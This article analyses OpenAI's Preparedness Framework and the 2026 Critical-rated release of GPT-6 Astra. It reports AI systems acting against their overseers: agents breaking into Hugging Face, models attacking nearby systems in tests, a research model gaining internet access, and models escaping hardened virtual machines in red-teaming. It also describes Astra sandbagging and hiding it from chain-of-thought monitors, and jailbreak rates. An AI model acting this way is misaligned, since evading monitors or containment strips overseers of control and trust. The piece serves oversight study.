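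### A comparison with rivals that did not use the clause

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Users can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, so OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace tried to imitate a well-equipped attacker. They trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at hacking puzzles and at biological tasks, giving it a web browser for the latter. They then compared it with other companies' open-weight models and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models.

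The retrained model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. The retrained model may have given the public slightly more biological capability than other open-weight models already did, but not substantially more. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the models.

This was reasoning about marginal risk, because part of the case for release was that similar models were already available. But OpenAI was not using Section 4.3. It had concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after the hostile training, so version 2 required no High safeguards for it to lower. The study also shows the effect of a moving baseline. The same model would have looked far more dangerous in a comparison made two years earlier, when the best open-weight models were much weaker.

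### Anthropic's version

Anthropic had a similar exception before OpenAI did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise, as OpenAI later did, to remain more protective than the rival. In version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Rivals' behaviour therefore now shapes Anthropic's whole policy, whereas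 in OpenAI's framework it remains grounds for a formal exception and one factor in the SAG's review.

### Whether OpenAI has used or changed the clause

The clause appears to stand as OpenAI wrote it in April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, did not mention rivals' releases. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the 2025 version of the framework. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for the evidence it should require before continuing its most advanced training runs. It has not said whether the revised Preparedness Framework will keep the clause.

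OpenAI does not appear to have invoked this clause. An adjustment would require a public acknowledgement. The August statement contains none and instead describes stricter safeguards and paused training. This evidence is not conclusive, and it does not show how much weight the Safety Advisory Group has given to competitors' models under Section 4.2, where OpenAI has no duty to announce anything.

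The question may soon become more urgent. According to Axios, Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that the company needed to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". If a competitor reaches Critical cyber capability and protects its model poorly, OpenAI will be in the situation that Section 4.3 describes.

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has no equivalent clause, though it allows OpenAI's risk assessments to draw on market analyses and lessons from other deployed models. OpenAI could try to justify weaker safeguards after a rival's release by arguing that a more dangerous market makes a higher level of remaining risk acceptable, but it would have to document that reasoning.

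## What happened when a model reached the Critical level in 2026

Version 2 comes closest to an absolute limit in its rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified protections that would meet a "Critical standard". Because the protections only have to be "specified", OpenAI could resume development after writing them down but before building them, though that development would still have to pass the "sufficiently minimize" test. Version 2 also doesn't define the Critical standard. Its requirements table refers to an appendix of example safeguards and controls for High models but gives no reference for Critical models.

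In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it did not update the framework in time.

### From the first warning to release

OpenAI first warned on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, after several days of tests. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had also told the US government that it would delay the release.

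On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It now monitored Astra automatically whenever the model used tools. This kind of monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. OpenAI also said it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would "evolve" the document.

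OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and, in the same post, judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

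### The evidence for the Critical rating

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model receives the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and its score combines its results from five attempts. Astra scored 100% across all 41 flaws.

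That score may overstate the model's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra had probably seen some of these old flaws before. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from the following year, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

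Expert-led tests gave more direct evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also linked several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

The published tests cover only a few targets, so someone reading the threshold's phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" strictly could have argued that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI still chose the higher rating, and it had much stronger evidence than it did for its High cyber rating in February.

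On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had taken over a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But the institute had not planted any way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over the network. The institute said the result supported the Critical rating for both models.

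### The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions of its own accord. Its published comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol include these:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak requests for forbidden cyber help that the model refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Simulated tests in which the model tried to attack nearby systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |
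| Samples in which the model obeyed an instruction controlling its written reasoning, as measured by the UK AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |

In the first row, the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. Some of that drop may come from the choice of prompts, though. OpenAI notes in the system card that its fixed set of jailbreak tests uses prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse.

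Attackers can also keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI had other defences, including automated filters and stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky. The safeguards' combined strength matters more than the refusal rate, but OpenAI gave no figure for it on 1 September. It wrote that day that it was still "performing a new wave of red-teaming" (simulated attacks on the safeguards), although it had already judged the safeguards sufficient. Two days later, it reported that it had performed new rounds of red-teaming.

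OpenAI based the second test on the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Astra's perfect score is encouraging, but the test resembles one known failure. On 9 September, after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that not observing failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

The increase in the third row is bad news because OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and a model with more control over that reasoning is harder to supervise. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, the monitors usually missed it. The company concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch" such behaviour reliably. This also makes any capability test harder to trust, because a model could use the same ability to look less dangerous than it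 is.

OpenAI had mostly seen Astra evade monitoring when told to, and in one test a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. The UK institute had not tested whether Astra actually escapes monitoring, and it ran out of time for its more realistic tests. So Astra seemed less likely than its predecessor to misbehave, but OpenAI was less likely to notice if it did. OpenAI did not estimate the combined effect of these two changes, or say what result would have made it postpone the release again.

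### What the halt rule achieved

OpenAI held back commercially valuable work, announced an alarming test result before it had to, and paid for expensive monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. Anthropic, however, argued that month that it did not need to pause as long as its own safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI probably would not have given a rival that advantage if it did not take its own policy seriously.

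It is harder to tell how much of the delay the framework caused. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI cited both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. The threshold's clearest effects are the pause on non-compliant Astra work, the extra monitoring of the model and its later release. OpenAI might have done some of this after the break-in anyway.

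OpenAI also never completely halted Astra's development. The halt rule applied from 7 August under the precautionary practice OpenAI had followed with earlier models, but some training and testing of Astra continued. As of 18 August, OpenAI had only "started implementing" the security requirements it described.

OpenAI could answer that those requirements were the Critical standard and that, having specified them, it could continue any work that met them. On that reading, the mandatory halt ended almost as soon as it began. The wording of version 2 permits this, but nobody outside the company can check it, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard before or after the release. It came closest on 1 September, when it wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" serious misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model, but it set no threshold for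 meeting either aim.

OpenAI did not publish a new framework before the release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. But OpenAI had substantially revised the rules in 2025. The company released its first Critical model under a policy that it had just called too narrow, and it does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by early December.

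In its 1 September post, OpenAI based Astra's release on the model's safeguards, and therefore on residual risk alone. It compared Astra only with its own earlier model, not with rivals' models, and did not use the marginal-risk clause. The weakness of this judgement was that OpenAI wrote the condition, left the standard unpublished and then decided that it had met the condition. Outside organisations tested what Astra could do and how easily OpenAI could supervise it, but OpenAI made the final judgement on the safeguards.

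### A second pause and a model held back

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause began only about three weeks after OpenAI had restarted the large training run. Either the August requirements were too weak or OpenAI had not applied them everywhere.

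OpenAI's response was broader than in August, when it had let work that met its requirements continue. It now moved frontier training into environments without live internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack these environments. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to isolate a program). It is good that OpenAI found these weaknesses itself, but because they existed, a list of required controls would have been poor evidence that the containment worked. That is a reason to be careful with any standard that a company can meet by specifying safeguards.

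In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is better evidence than the August delay that OpenAI will withhold a finished product on safety grounds. Outsiders could learn more from the decision if they knew where the bar was, and whether GPT-6.1 had missed a framework requirement or some other internal test.

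### The move to safety cases

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models.

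A Chinese-language article by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The training team argues that the run is safe, explaining how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague from outside the team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not respond in time to a high-priority safety alert.

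This would fix some of the faults that Astra exposed. Under version 2, the strictest duties during development begin only when a model has reached Critical or seems likely to. A safety case would be required before each frontier run, whether or not OpenAI had already found a dangerous ability. The veto would also be a real change, since the Safety Advisory Group can only advise, though everyone with a veto would be an OpenAI executive.

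A safety case also needs a specific conclusion to support, and OpenAI still has not stated what level of risk is acceptable. At least for now, the dissenting report might help more than a number would, because a hostile reader may notice a threat that the safety case omits, and a percentage would not reveal that omission. OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to keep changing them.

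### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleged that the company had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result. The case therefore concerns the July incident, not the release of Astra, but it is relevant to a weakness in the framework.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the agents in that incident to test the full extent of their cyber abilities, as version 2 calls for. It later concluded that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The model was therefore more dangerous during internal testing than in public use.

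It is unclear whether the misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also cover an evaluation. OpenAI might therefore have a credible argument that it followed its policy, but doing so doesn't prove that its precautions were reasonable. If the court rules on whether they were, someone other than OpenAI will have judged its safeguards.

### The proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI had begun to look for a way to slow down without losing ground to competitors. At a staff meeting in September, its CEO, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). By the end of November, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed a more developed plan in a company post.

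*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the plan. Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing the next limit. They would use several tests, along with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to judge when a model had reached a limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, which is a sensible place to start because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

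The plan would reverse the logic of the marginal-risk clause, because a careless rival would have to stop at the same point as OpenAI, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national rules based on capability, while working with other laboratories on voluntary standards in the meantime. Under a voluntary agreement, the original problem would remain if one major developer stayed out.

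Altman and Brockman left open the exact threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass the check. They also want the limits to change as confidence in safety improves and as human abilities grow. One reason for this is that people with better tools may be able to supervise stronger systems. But AI could supply much of that growth in human ability, in which case each generation of models would help raise the limit for the next. Fixing the human baseline at a set date, as the biology threshold does with 2021, would prevent that.
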